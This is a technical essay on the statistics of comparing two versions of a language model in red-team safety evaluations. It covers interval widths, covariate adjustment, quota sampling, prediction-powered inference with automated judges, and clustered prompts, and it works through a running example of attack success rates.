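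An interval that correctly accounts for the choice of problems is therefore about four times as wide as an interval for the fixed set needs to be. For Gemini 3 Flash, the fixed-set interval was 4.4 percentage points wide, the pooled interval 6.9 and the interval for new problems 13.3. For Qwen-Turbo, which almost always gave the same result on repeated runs, the widths were 1.9, 8.4 and 18.6.

The temperature of 0.3 explains part of the contrast with Wang, but more of it arises because Zhou and colleagues measured the scores of single models, while Wang measured differences between models. Taking a difference largely cancels the difficulty that two models share but leaves the randomness of their answers.

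Wang's online table, which lists single scores and differences for the same 150 models, makes this visible. The standard errors are in percentage points, and the last column follows from the other two:

| Benchmark and quantity | Total standard error | Data standard error | Interval too wide for the fixed set, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one model | 2.2 | 1.8 | about 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified, difference | 1.9 | 0.22 | about 1% |
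| SWE-bench Pro, one model | 1.6 | 1.3 | about 70% |
| SWE-bench Pro, difference | 1.5 | 0.25 | about 1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, subtracting one model's score from another's reduces the data variance from 3.2 to 0.05 squared percentage points but roughly doubles the prediction variance, from 1.6 to 3.6.

Such complete cancellation requires very similar models. A data standard error of 0.22 points on 500 questions means that the true difference between two models on any one question is typically only about 5 percentage points from the average across questions. That would be surprising for unrelated systems but is plausible for checkpoints of the same model. Safety training may well have more uneven effects. In the running example, the developer trained the new version against role-play only, and the true difference is 20 points from its average on every prompt.

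The figures from Zhou and colleagues are also evidence of a larger excess in a paired comparison. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 69.1% of runs and Qwen-Plus 63.6%. The fixed-set standard error of this difference, calculated from the published within-problem variances, is 1.6 points, so the 5.5-point gap is well established for these 99 problems. But when Zhou and colleagues used a paired analysis that allowed for the choice of problems, they could not separate the two models at the 95% level, so their standard error must have been at least 2.8 points.

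Their method resamples the problems and then the runs, so it counts some of the prediction noise twice. Without that noise, the pair-based standard error would still be at least 2.4 points. The pair-based interval for this comparison is so at least 50% too wide for the fixed set with five runs, and at least 13% too wide with one. But these two models come from different companies, and should differ more from problem to problem than two versions of one model.

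### Intervals built for a fixed benchmark

Keller and colleagues confirm the single-model result on other tests. NIST plots interval widths on GPQA-Diamond science questions for some of the 22 models in their evaluation. The usual intervals are much wider than fixed-set intervals calculated from repeated trials of each question. They are also the widest of three kinds of interval for accuracy on similar questions in general. Intervals that use repeated trials are narrower. Those from a mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every system, are narrower still but require more assumptions. NIST's article gives no ratios between the widths, and it covers the accuracy of single models rather than paired differences.

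The same article shows that the usual interval can overstate the uncertainty by different amounts on two tests with equal average scores. A set of models scored about 83% on two groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently, and their accuracy varied more from question to question in that group. For a fixed set of questions, the usual interval therefore overstates the uncertainty more on the table questions than on the fallacy questions.

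Ye builds intervals for quantities measured on a fixed benchmark, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half of the time. Ordinary methods use the variance that would arise if every problem were drawn afresh. Ye fitted a distribution of success probabilities to real answers from several models, then calculated this variance and the fixed-set variance for 128 runs per problem. The fixed-set variance was typically 5.8% of the ordinary one, so the ordinary standard error is about four times too large. This matches Zhou and colleagues' result for single models.

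Even so, Ye's intervals are not always shorter than the alternatives. Ye compares them with a simpler fixed-set method, called the two-stage band, and with AMARI, a method that Nikolaos Ignatiadis and Stefan Wager published in 2022 for a population of problems. AMARI relies on a large-sample approximation. A figure below 1 means that Ye's interval was narrower:

| Median ratio of widths | 32 runs | 128 runs | 512 runs |
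|---|---|---|---|
| Ye's interval ÷ two-stage band, simulations | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Ye's interval ÷ AMARI, simulations | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Ye's interval ÷ AMARI, pooled real answers | 1.41 | 1.29 | not run |

Before running these comparisons, Ye decided to claim a narrower interval only if the median ratio in the simulations was at most 0.90 at both 128 and 512 runs. The comparison with AMARI failed this test at 128 runs.

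The guarantee behind Ye's interval makes it wider, which offsets much of the narrowing from the smaller variance. The guarantee holds for any number of problems and runs, and for every quantity of this type at once. In simulations, the limits it relies on failed at most 0.2% of the time, although the method allows 5%.

A tester who wants only an average difference can use the simpler $\hat V_{\text{fix}}$, but its interval depends on a normal approximation. When Zhou and colleagues simulated the single-model version, nominal 95% intervals contained the fixed-set value between 91.3% and 94.5% of the time. Coverage was lowest for a simulated model that almost always repeated its result, because few problems then provide information about the noise.

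Ye also compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each model answered each of 1,060 mathematics problems 128 times. For the increase in the share of problems solved at least half of the time, Ye's method gives an interval of 1.5 to 15.6 percentage points. The two-stage band gives −9.5 to 27.0, and AMARI gives −7.0 to 24.3. Both of these wider intervals include zero, so neither shows an improvement.

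Ye compares two versions of one model over many runs on the same questions, which closely resembles a red-team comparison. But Ye calculates a separate interval for each version and then combines them, which ignores the pairing. Ye leaves a properly paired method as an open problem. The counts for both versions are public, so another researcher could directly calculate the excess for the average difference between them.

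### Repeated runs on harmful prompts

All the measurements so far come from capability benchmarks, in which a score of 1 means a correct answer. Wang warns that the findings may not hold for other kinds of evaluation. Results for refusal of harmful requests could differ, because a developer can change how a model responds to one category of request without changing how it responds to others.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the comparison needed. It tested one model at successive stages of post-training on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on similar themes. When the prompts were in a disguised format, refusals of the harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%. Five prompts changed from refused to not refused and none changed the other way, so the pair-based standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The true standard error for these 100 prompts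 could be anything from zero, if the same five prompts would change every time, to about 2.2 points, if which prompts change is largely random.

The paper also reports that repeating a test moved the gap between harmful and harmless refusals by 0.01 to 0.06, while the gap widened by 0.26 over all of post-training. But the range from repeated tests is for the test as a whole. It does not give the within-prompt variance at each stage, which is needed to work out how much of the pair-based interval is excess.

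*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides more detailed data on repeated runs. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, the highest tested, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At zero, the range was 4.9% to 12.0%. So even at the highest temperature, at least three quarters of the prompts received the same label all five times, much as in the programming study.

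These figures allow a rough split of the variance for Qwen 2.5, one of the four models. At a temperature of 1.0, 22.8% of its prompts changed label, and on average 6.8% of a prompt's runs differed from the most common label. One differing run in five implies a within-prompt variance of 0.2, and two imply 0.3, so the average over all prompts is at most about 0.057. The model refused 81.3% of the time over all temperatures, which gives a total variance of about 0.152. For this model's refusal rate, the usual interval from one run is therefore at least about 60% too wide for the fixed set of prompts, close to the 70% on the software benchmarks.

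Larsen also tested Qwen 3, a later generation from the same developer, on the same prompts. How much of the variation in prompt difficulty cancels in a comparison depends on whether the two models respond inconsistently or comply on the same prompts. Separate figures for each model do not show this.

Another way to report repeated safety tests is to count the cases in which at least one run fails. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, calls this Fail@k, where $k$ is the number of runs. Fail@k rose with every added run for every model tested. It suits a user worried about an attacker who can try several times, but it does not appear to measure variance.

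It still contains half of what a tester needs. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. Subtracting $p$ leaves $p(1-p)$, which is the within-prompt variance. A version's average within-prompt variance is therefore Fail@2 minus Fail@1. In the running example, the old version has a Fail@1 of 0.35 and a Fail@2 of 0.515, while the new version has 0.15 and 0.275. The two increases add up to 0.29, the same average variance of the difference as before. Dividing 0.29 by the number of prompts gives the true variance of a single-run comparison for the fixed set.

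The other half is the standard error from the paired-differences test that Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot tell how much of that standard error is excess.

No published study appears to have measured the excess for two versions of a model on attack prompts. Running each version twice on 200 prompts would take only 800 responses, and the prompt-by-prompt scores would be enough to estimate both variances. Until someone publishes such data, the range of about 1% to 12% for one run is a reasonable guess when the versions are closely related and the temperature is normal. The range is probably too low when the developer has trained the new version against particular kinds of attack, or when the tester runs both versions at a temperature near zero.

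## Which covariate adjustments tighten the interval for two model versions

In a matched-pair experiment, the adjustment that lowers the true variance corrects the effect estimate for differences between partners, such as one classroom's higher score on an earlier test. Two versions of a model answer the same prompt, so every property of the prompt is the same for both. The within-pair covariate difference $\Delta w_i$ is therefore zero for every prompt, and the adjusted estimate $\bar d-\hat\beta\,\overline{\Delta w}$ equals the unadjusted estimate $\bar d$.

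In the variance formula that Bai and colleagues derive for matched-pair experiments, covariate adjustment affects only one term, which measures how far partners still differ in their expected outcomes. Experimenters can't match two people or two villages perfectly, but giving both model versions the same prompt makes this term zero from the start. The tester therefore loses no precision by not adjusting for features of the prompt.

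When people judge the responses, different reviewers may score the two versions on the same prompt, which leaves a difference within the pair. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement rates from below 0.4 to above 0.8 among seven reviewers at a technology company. If reviewers are assigned at random, the tester can adjust for the reviewer. It is simpler to have one person score both responses without knowing which version wrote them.

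All other usable covariates describe the prompt: its harm category, attack type, language or difficulty. Difficulty is best measured by running the prompts on a third model. Question writers are poor judges of it, at least for science questions, where Keller and colleagues found that writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions were hard for language models. The tester can also run a third model on each prompt as many times as they like. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) relies on this when it uses other models' answers to make an estimate more precise.

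A valid adjustment for difficulty needs a measure that doesn't use the two versions' own scores from the same test. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) groups prompts by their average score across all the models it evaluates, to repair a test set that had lost its hard questions. In a comparison of two versions, the same grouping would treat chance as a property of the prompt. Suppose the tester in the running example sorts the 200 prompts by whether neither, one or both versions failed. Every difference is 0 in the first and last groups, so the remaining variation looks smaller than it is. The standard error comes out at 0.0362, below the true value of 0.0381 for the fixed set.

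### A fixed set of prompts

For a fixed set of prompts, adjusting for a prompt covariate leaves the estimate at $\bar d$ but can improve the variance estimate. The tester regresses the score differences on the centred prompt covariates, following Fogarty, and computes the interval from the residuals.

In the running example, the covariate is 1 for role-play and 0 for a direct request. Each residual is a prompt's difference minus the average difference in its category. The standard error falls from 0.0406 to 0.0381, which makes the interval 6% shorter. The adjusted standard error equals the true value because the true difference is the same for every prompt in a category.

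Real categories are less uniform. Suppose instead that the new version never fails on 50 of the role-play prompts and fails 40% of the time on the other 50. The category averages are unchanged and the regression still gives a standard error of 0.0381, but the true standard error is now 0.0367. With a single run per version, a randomly chosen role-play prompt has the same chances of producing a difference of −1, 0 or 1 in both cases, so we can't use the category to tell the two cases apart.

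A second run of each version would distinguish them and, unlike the regression, would also lower the true standard error. The regression is therefore useful mainly when a second run is impossible or expensive because the old version is no longer available, the provider returns stored answers, or people have to judge every response.

Even a perfect covariate can't shorten the interval much with one run. The excess width estimated in the previous section was roughly 1% to 12% for closely related versions, so removing all of it would shorten the interval by 1% to 11%. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) includes data for a similar calculation on two unrelated models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Llama's lead ranged from 0.3 percentage points in one subject to 31.6 in another, but the differences within a typical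 subject had a standard deviation of 40 points. Even if half of the subjects had been at each end of that range, adjusting for subject would have shortened the interval by only about 7%.

The gain from covariate adjustment is larger when the tester has averaged several runs, but those runs already provide a better variance estimate for the fixed set.

### A population with unknown category shares

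The same regression makes the interval too narrow for a wider population of prompts, because another random draw would contain a different number of role-play prompts. The regression also makes the interval too narrow for a wider population in experiments.

If half the prompts in the population are role-play, the number of role-play prompts in a random draw of 200 has a standard deviation of about 7. Replacing one direct request with a role-play prompt changes the average true difference by −0.40/200, or −0.002, so variation in the mix contributes a standard error of 0.0141. Combining this with the standard error of 0.0381 gives √(0.0381² + 0.0141²) = 0.0406, the pair-based figure.

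With one run per version, a nominal 95% interval based on the regression's standard error of 0.0381 covers the population difference about 93% of the time, and with five runs coverage falls to 87%. Coverage keeps falling as runs are added, because the regression's standard error shrinks towards zero while the uncertainty about the category mix stays at 0.0141. The pair-based interval is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants to make a claim about other prompts and knows nothing about the category shares in the population.

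### Prompt sets built by quota

Developers often build prompt sets with a fixed number of prompts for each category. If the tester draws the prompts within each category at random, another draw would change the prompts but not the number in each category.

Let category $c$ contribute $n_c$ of the $n$ prompts. Over the draw and the randomness of text generation, a difference in that category has a mean of $\delta_c$ and a variance of $\sigma_c^2$. The overall average $\bar d$ is the sum of the category averages, each weighted by its share $n_c/n$. The draws in different categories are independent, so

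$$V_{\text{quota}}=\sum_c\Big(\frac{n_c}{n}\Big)^2\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}$$

Hait gives the same formula for paired comparisons with arbitrary weights. The tester estimates each $\sigma_c^2$ with the sample variance of the differences in that category, which requires at least two prompts per category.

The matched-pair derivation, with $\delta_c$ in place of the pair effects, gives the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]-V_{\text{quota}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_c(\delta_c-\bar\delta)^2$$

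where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the $\delta_c$, weighted by the quotas. The pair-based estimate is thus conservative for a quota sample even when the target is a population, provided that the quotas match the population's shares. In the running example it gives 0.0406 when the true standard error is 0.0381.

The quota formula is identical to one of Fogarty's two regression estimates when the covariates are category indicators. That estimate is therefore correct for a quota sample, although it gives too narrow an interval for a simple random draw. The tester has to know how the prompts were selected before choosing between the two estimates.

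*Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates the classical survey-sampling theorem that, in a large population, a random sample with proportional quotas gives a smaller variance than a simple random sample. The gain is usually modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to sort test questions into five groups before testing a larger one. With proportional quotas, the mean squared error was 91% of that under simple random sampling, which corresponds to an interval about 4% shorter.

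A tester can do somewhat better by assigning more prompts to categories whose differences vary more. The best choice, Neyman allocation, makes each quota proportional to the category's share of the population times its standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In the same study, an approximation to this rule reduced the remaining error to about 84%. In the running example, Neyman allocation would mean using 80 direct requests and 120 role-play prompts, with each category still counting for half of the result. The standard error would fall only from 0.0381 to 0.0374.

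### Weighting the results by known category shares

Quotas are not the only way to remove uncertainty about the mix. A tester who has drawn prompts at random but knows the population's category shares can correct the estimate afterwards. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes this method, called post-stratification, as splitting a population into similar groups, estimating quality within each and averaging with the true group sizes. Write $q_c$ for the known share of category $c$ and $\bar d_c$ for the average difference among its test prompts:

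$$\hat\delta_{\text{post}}=\sum_c q_c\,\bar d_c\qquad\text{with variance}\qquad\sum_c q_c^2\,\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}$$

If a sample from a population split evenly between direct requests and role-play prompts happens to contain 107 direct requests and 93 role-play prompts, the tester still gives each category a weight of one half. The smaller standard error is valid here because the weighting changes the estimate so that it no longer depends on the chance mix of prompts in the sample.

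The table shows how the correct standard error depends on the target and on how the prompts are selected. It uses the version of the example in which role-play prompts differ among themselves. In every case, the pair-based standard error is 0.0406 and the within-category one is about 0.0381.

| Target | Selection of prompts | Correct standard error | Pair-based | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
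| These 200 prompts | Any | 0.0367 | Too large | Too large, but less so |
| Population | Quotas that match its shares | 0.0381 | Too large | Correct |
| Population | Random draw, shares known and used as weights | 0.0382 | Too large | About right |
| Population | Random draw, shares unknown | 0.0406 | Correct | Too small |

Weights can also move the target away from the mix in the test set. Suppose that role-play makes up only 5% of expected use. The estimate in the running example is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−0.40) = −0.02. The standard error is

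$$\sqrt{0.95^2\times\frac{0.18}{100}+0.05^2\times\frac{0.40}{100}}=0.040$$

The standard error is almost the same as before, but the estimated improvement is ten times smaller. The interval runs from −9.9 to 5.9 percentage points, so the tester can no longer tell whether the new version is better in expected use. Nearly all the weight is now on the 100 direct requests rather than the 100 role-play prompts. With 190 direct requests and 10 role-play prompts, the standard error would be 0.031. At that ratio, detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points with 80% probability would take about 3,700 prompts.

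Weights matter less when the difference between two models is similar everywhere, or when the alternative weights are close together. Hait calculated Llama's lead on MMLU as 9.8 points with equal weights for all subjects, 10.7 with weights proportional to the number of questions, and 10.5 with double weight for scientific subjects. Hait points out that these three sets of weights are deliberately similar, so the results provide little evidence about a severe change in use.

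*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting each domain's score by how often users encounter that domain. In its baseline model, a benchmark that weights every region of the task space equally understates users' average error by half, because users spend more time in the large regions where the AI is weak.

The shares have to come from a representative record of use. Complaints and ratings are a poor source because users mostly respond when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployed system whose quality appeared to be 34% in raw feedback but 83% after correction. Shares of attacks are even harder to estimate because attackers will abandon role-play once it stops working. A tester can at least publish the result for each category so readers can apply their own weights.

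A tester can publish a separate interval for each category and still report a precise overall interval, but should not build the overall interval from the separate ones. In the running example, the margins of error are 8.3 points for direct requests and 12.4 for role-play. Their average is 10.4 points, but the correct margin for the overall average is 7.5 because errors in the two categories partly cancel. Hait shows that with $J$ equal categories, this shortcut makes the interval at least $\sqrt J$ times too wide in large samples.

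### Using unscored prompts and cheap scores

Post-stratification is a special case of a method that also works with numerical covariates. Suppose that a developer has a pool of $N$ prompts, including the $n$ in the test, and knows how often each one succeeded against an earlier model. Call this covariate $x_i$, its average in the pool $\mu_x$ and its average in the test $\bar x$. The tester corrects for the chance difference between the two averages:

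$$\hat\delta_{\text{cv}}=\bar d-\hat\beta(\bar x-\mu_x)$$

Statisticians call $x$ a control variate. The slope $\hat\beta$ comes from the same regression as for the fixed set. The only difference is that the tester centres $x$ on its pool average instead of its test average, which changes the estimate as well as the variance.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single difference over the population and $\rho^2$ the share of that variance which the covariate explains. If the pool is itself a random sample from the population, the variance in large samples is

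$$V_{\text{cv}}=\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2\rho^2}{N}$$

If every prompt is scored, $N$ equals $n$ and the adjustment does not reduce the standard error. As the pool grows, the second term approaches zero and the standard error approaches $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times its unadjusted value.

With one run per version, a property of the prompt can explain little of the variance, because it can predict the true difference on a prompt but not the randomness of the two responses. In the running example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.33, of which variation in the true difference accounts for 0.04. The best possible covariate therefore has a $\rho^2$ of 0.12 and shortens the interval by 6%. When five runs are averaged, the best possible covariate has a $\rho^2$ of 0.41 and shortens the interval by 23%.

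Ruan and colleagues report gains of this size in practice. Their method takes covariates from earlier rounds of evaluation, which have enough prompts to give precise averages. In two studies of models that generate three-dimensional objects, one on defects and one on safety, it reduced the standard deviation of the estimate by about 5% to 10%, equivalent to using 11% to 23% more prompts. The method requires the mix of prompts to be comparable from one round to the next, so a developer who has just added a new family of attacks can't use the old averages.

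An automated judge can explain far more, because it reads the responses themselves. This helps when the target is what human experts would say but experts can review only some of the responses. The tester runs both versions on all $N$ prompts, has the automated judge score everything, and asks experts to review a random subset of $n$ prompts. Write $y_i$ for the difference between the versions in the experts' scores and $f_i$ for the difference in the automated scores. The estimate is

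$$\hat\delta_{\text{ppi}}=\bar y+\lambda(\mu_f-\bar f)$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar f$ are averages over the reviewed prompts, $\mu_f$ is the average over all prompts, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight the automated scores get. This is prediction-powered inference. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the automated judge is biased.

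Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the variance formula to calculate how many expert reviews a study needs. Suppose a study would need 200 expert reviews without automated scores, and the automated scores explain 70% of the variance of the experts' scores. The study then needs 65 expert reviews if 2,000 items are scored automatically, or about 93 if 400 are. However many items are scored automatically, it still needs at least 60 expert reviews, which is 30% of the original 200. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) gives the same limit, stating that the method saves at most a share $\rho^2$ of the human reviews.

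When comparing two versions, each item is a prompt with two responses, so 65 items require 130 reviews. The tester also has to measure $\rho^2$ on the differences between the paired scores. A judge that agrees well with experts about single responses may predict these differences less well, because subtracting the scores cancels the prompt difficulty shared by both versions but not the judge's errors.

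Kim also shows how to divide the reviews among categories. If the automated scores explain 80% of the variance in one half of the items and 30% in the other, the plan with the fewest reviews assigns 33 to the first half and 61 to the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 under equal sampling. The largest reduction in Kim's examples is 12.9%, when the judge is excellent in one category and nearly useless in the other.

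The choice of $\lambda$ matters when the automated judge is weak. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance that remains after subtracting the automated score at full weight ($\lambda = 1$). If the expert and automated scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.4, this variance is 1.2 times that of the expert scores alone, so the automated scores make the estimate less precise. With the best $\lambda$, which is 0.4 here for a large pool, the ratio is 0.84.

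But the tester has to estimate that best value from the few expert reviews, which adds variance. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that for normally distributed scores and an unlimited pool, the method beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 reviewed items and 0.07 with 200. They also find that using the same reviews to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate the variance can make the interval too narrow. The tester can avoid the bias in the estimate by choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the reviews and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves, but this raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.10.

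If the target is only the $N$ prompts and responses already collected, the variance is smaller. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* gives it as

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

The same paper examines whether experts' reviews from related tasks can improve the automated scores. It proves that rescaling and shifting the scores adds nothing in large samples once the tester has tuned $\lambda$, because doing so does not change their correlation with the experts' scores. Reviews from related tasks help only if they reveal a curved relationship between the two sets of scores.

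These adjustments don't help a tester who already uses an automated judge to determine what counts as a success, because the tester has no expert reviews to save and can run more prompts instead.

### Variables that the version affects

A valid covariate's value is fixed before either version answers. Response length, refusal and the number of turns in a conversation are not valid covariates, because each may change with the version. Adjusting for them removes part of the difference the tester wants to measure.

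Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, shows how adjusting for a covariate that training changes can mislead. Han trained a model to write short, plain answers and then checked how often it volunteered required warnings about investment risk. The trained version gave them about 22 percentage points less often than the original. A regression that included the logarithm of response length reversed the sign, suggesting that the training had made warnings more frequent. Han rejected this result because the training itself had shortened the responses.

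To learn what length contributed, Han instead told both versions how long their answers should be. The trained version was 3 to 5 points behind at 400 and 800 characters, and there was no clear difference at 100 and 200. This experiment addresses the legitimate but different question of how the versions compare when users ask for answers of equal length. Users who don't ask for a particular length still get fewer warnings.

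AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard for chat models, uses a statistical adjustment to make a similar change to the quantity it estimates. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), its length-controlled score estimates what the result would be if every model's outputs were as long as the baseline's. The estimate is reliable only if the models sometimes produce outputs of comparable length, which the leaderboard does not check. In a red-team test this condition would often fail, since refusals are short and harmful instructions are long.

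Leaving out refusals is just as misleading. Suppose the old version answers 50 of 100 prompts and 25 of the answers are harmful. The new version gives the same 25 harmful answers but refuses 20 of the prompts that the old one answered harmlessly. The attack success rate among answered prompts rises from 50% to 83%, although no response has become more harmful. The rate over all 100 prompts is 25% for both versions.

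Restricting the comparison to prompts that both versions answered does not solve the problem, because the versions still determine which prompts remain. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compares four sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers by 5.7, 9.1, 2.5 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. On prompts with a recorded answer in both modes, the increases were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points. The restriction changed these estimates by at most 0.7 points, but its effect could be larger in other comparisons.

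Adjusting for the number of turns has the same problem. An automated attacker that stops at its first success needs fewer turns against a weak version, so adjusting for turns removes some of the new version's advantage. A turn limit doesn't cause this problem if the tester sets it in advance and applies it to both versions.

An automated judge's score also depends on the version, but prediction-powered inference can safely use it. Its correction is the average automated score over all prompts minus the average over the reviewed prompts. Because the experts review a random sample of prompts, this correction is zero on average and does not bias the estimated difference between versions. Regression on response length can distort that difference because lengths differ systematically between versions.

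### Many covariates, few prompts

Ten harm categories, five attack types and four languages make 200 combinations. With 200 prompts and an indicator for every combination, the regression would fit each difference exactly and leave no residuals.

Well before that point, with 40 categories of five prompts each, the plain residual variance is already 20% too small, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true difference only about 92% of the time. Fogarty's leverage corrections prevent this, but in groups this small the HC3 version makes the variance estimate 25% too large.

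Extra categories also raise the variance of a post-stratified estimate, because some of them will contain few prompts by chance. With $J$ equally common categories, the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1+(J-1)/n$. The two categories in the running example lower the variance by 12%. If the tester divided them further into about 28 categories in total, and the finer categories predicted nothing more, the added variance would cancel that reduction.

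A tester with a few hundred prompts is better off with one or two covariates that plausibly predict where the new training worked, usually the attack types that the developer trained against. The tester has to choose them before seeing the scores, because anyone who searches through many covariates will find some that fit the noise.

### Mixed models

The mixed models of Keller and colleagues gain precision from assumptions about question difficulty and system ability. According to NIST, evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and well-specified models give estimates of generalized accuracy close to the simple averages.

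For two versions, the important assumption in the simplest mixed model is that the new version shifts the log-odds of failure by the same amount on every prompt. This rules out most of the effect heterogeneity that creates the excess. If the assumption is wrong and the tester has repeated runs, the model's interval shrinks with every run as if the effect did not vary between prompts, and becomes too narrow for the population target.

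The estimates for individual categories suffer too. Suppose that the tester in the running example fits a model with one effect for the category and one for the version. With enough data, these are its fitted failure rates next to the true ones:

| Prompt type | Old version, true | Old version, fitted | New version, true | New version, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
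| Role-play | 60% | 55% | 20% | 25% |

The overall difference is still −0.20, but the fitted model estimates an improvement of about 10 points on direct requests, where nothing has changed. If the tester then weights the categories by expected use, with 5% role-play, the estimated difference is −0.11 instead of −0.02.

The tester could find the error by comparing the fitted rates with the observed ones, and correct it by allowing a separate version effect in each category. The model would then reproduce the simple category averages and lose most of its advantage in precision. The tester can also let the version effect vary from prompt to prompt, but needs repeated runs to separate that variation from the randomness of the responses.

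## When the interval is too narrow or centred on the wrong value

The pair-based variance estimate is conservative only if the differences $d_i$ vary independently. The derivation of the excess used this independence to add up their variances. The interval also needs enough non-zero differences for the normal approximation to work, and scores that mean the same thing for both versions. If the scores mean different things, the interval is centred on the wrong value, and testing more prompts only narrows it around that value.

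### Related prompts

Test sets often contain clusters, which are groups of similar prompts such as ten wordings of one request or one request in ten languages. A new sample from the population would replace the whole cluster, so ten related prompts provide less information about the population than ten unrelated ones.

For paired comparisons, Miller gives a formula that adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

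$$\hat V_{\text{clus}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2$$

If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the clustered estimate exceeds the pair-based one. If they are unrelated, they largely cancel and the two estimates are about equal. With $G$ clusters of equal size, the clustered formula gives the same result as averaging the differences in each cluster and applying the pair-based formula to the $G$ averages, apart from a factor of $(G-1)/G$.

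Suppose that the 200 prompts in the running example come from 20 scenarios, each in ten wordings, and that ten of the scenarios are role-play. The new version never fails in five of the role-play scenarios and fails 40% of the time in the other five. The pair-based standard error is still about 0.0406. But the true differences have a variance of 0.06, and a random draw of 20 scenarios averages only 20 true differences, one per scenario. The within-prompt variance of a difference averages 0.27, so the true variance for the population target is 0.06/20 + 0.27/200. The true standard error is therefore 0.066, and the nominal 95% interval covers the population difference only about 77% of the time.

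Repeated runs make the shortfall worse. With five runs per version, the pair-based standard error falls to 0.024, but the true one falls only to 0.057, because the differences between scenarios remain. Coverage drops to about 59%.

None of this affects the fixed-set target. The versions generate each answer separately, so the true standard error for these 200 prompts is 0.0367 and the pair-based estimate is still conservative.

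Miller measured the effect of clustering on real tests of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for single models' scores. Comparing two versions largely cancels out the difficulty of each passage, so the ratio should usually be smaller. It can still be large when the new training works in some scenarios and not in others, as in the example above.

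The clustered formula needs a fair number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* compared samples with many and few clusters using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. A small model's score had a standard deviation between draws of 2.65 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

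Resampling whole templates, which serves much the same purpose as the clustered formula, raised coverage to only 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole code repositories produced intervals that covered the true value 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories. When the tasks came from one repository, the intervals never covered the true value, because there was no other repository to resample.

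The paper's remedy is to borrow the missing information from earlier evaluations. If two problems from the same source have a correlation of $\rho$, and each source supplies $m$ problems, the analyst multiplies the ordinary standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the GSM-Symbolic experiment, $\rho$ was 0.74 and the factor for ten variants was 2.77. Widening the intervals this way restored coverage to 93–98%. It worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

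A developer can use the same method to compare two versions, but must estimate $\rho$ from differences between earlier versions. In the example with 20 scenarios, $\rho$ is 0.18, which gives a factor of 1.62 and the correct standard error of 0.066.

Items that share a label do not always form a cluster. *How Many Sources* grouped another set of mathematics problems by subject and difficulty. The ordinary interval covered the true value 58% of the time when the mix of groups varied between draws, and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. Filling harm categories by quota fixes their mix, so the categories are not clusters, although the scenarios within them may be.

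### When almost no attack succeeds

If neither version fails on any of 200 prompts, every difference is zero, so the pair-based standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Taken literally, this interval would mean that the two versions are certainly equal on every prompt an attacker might write.

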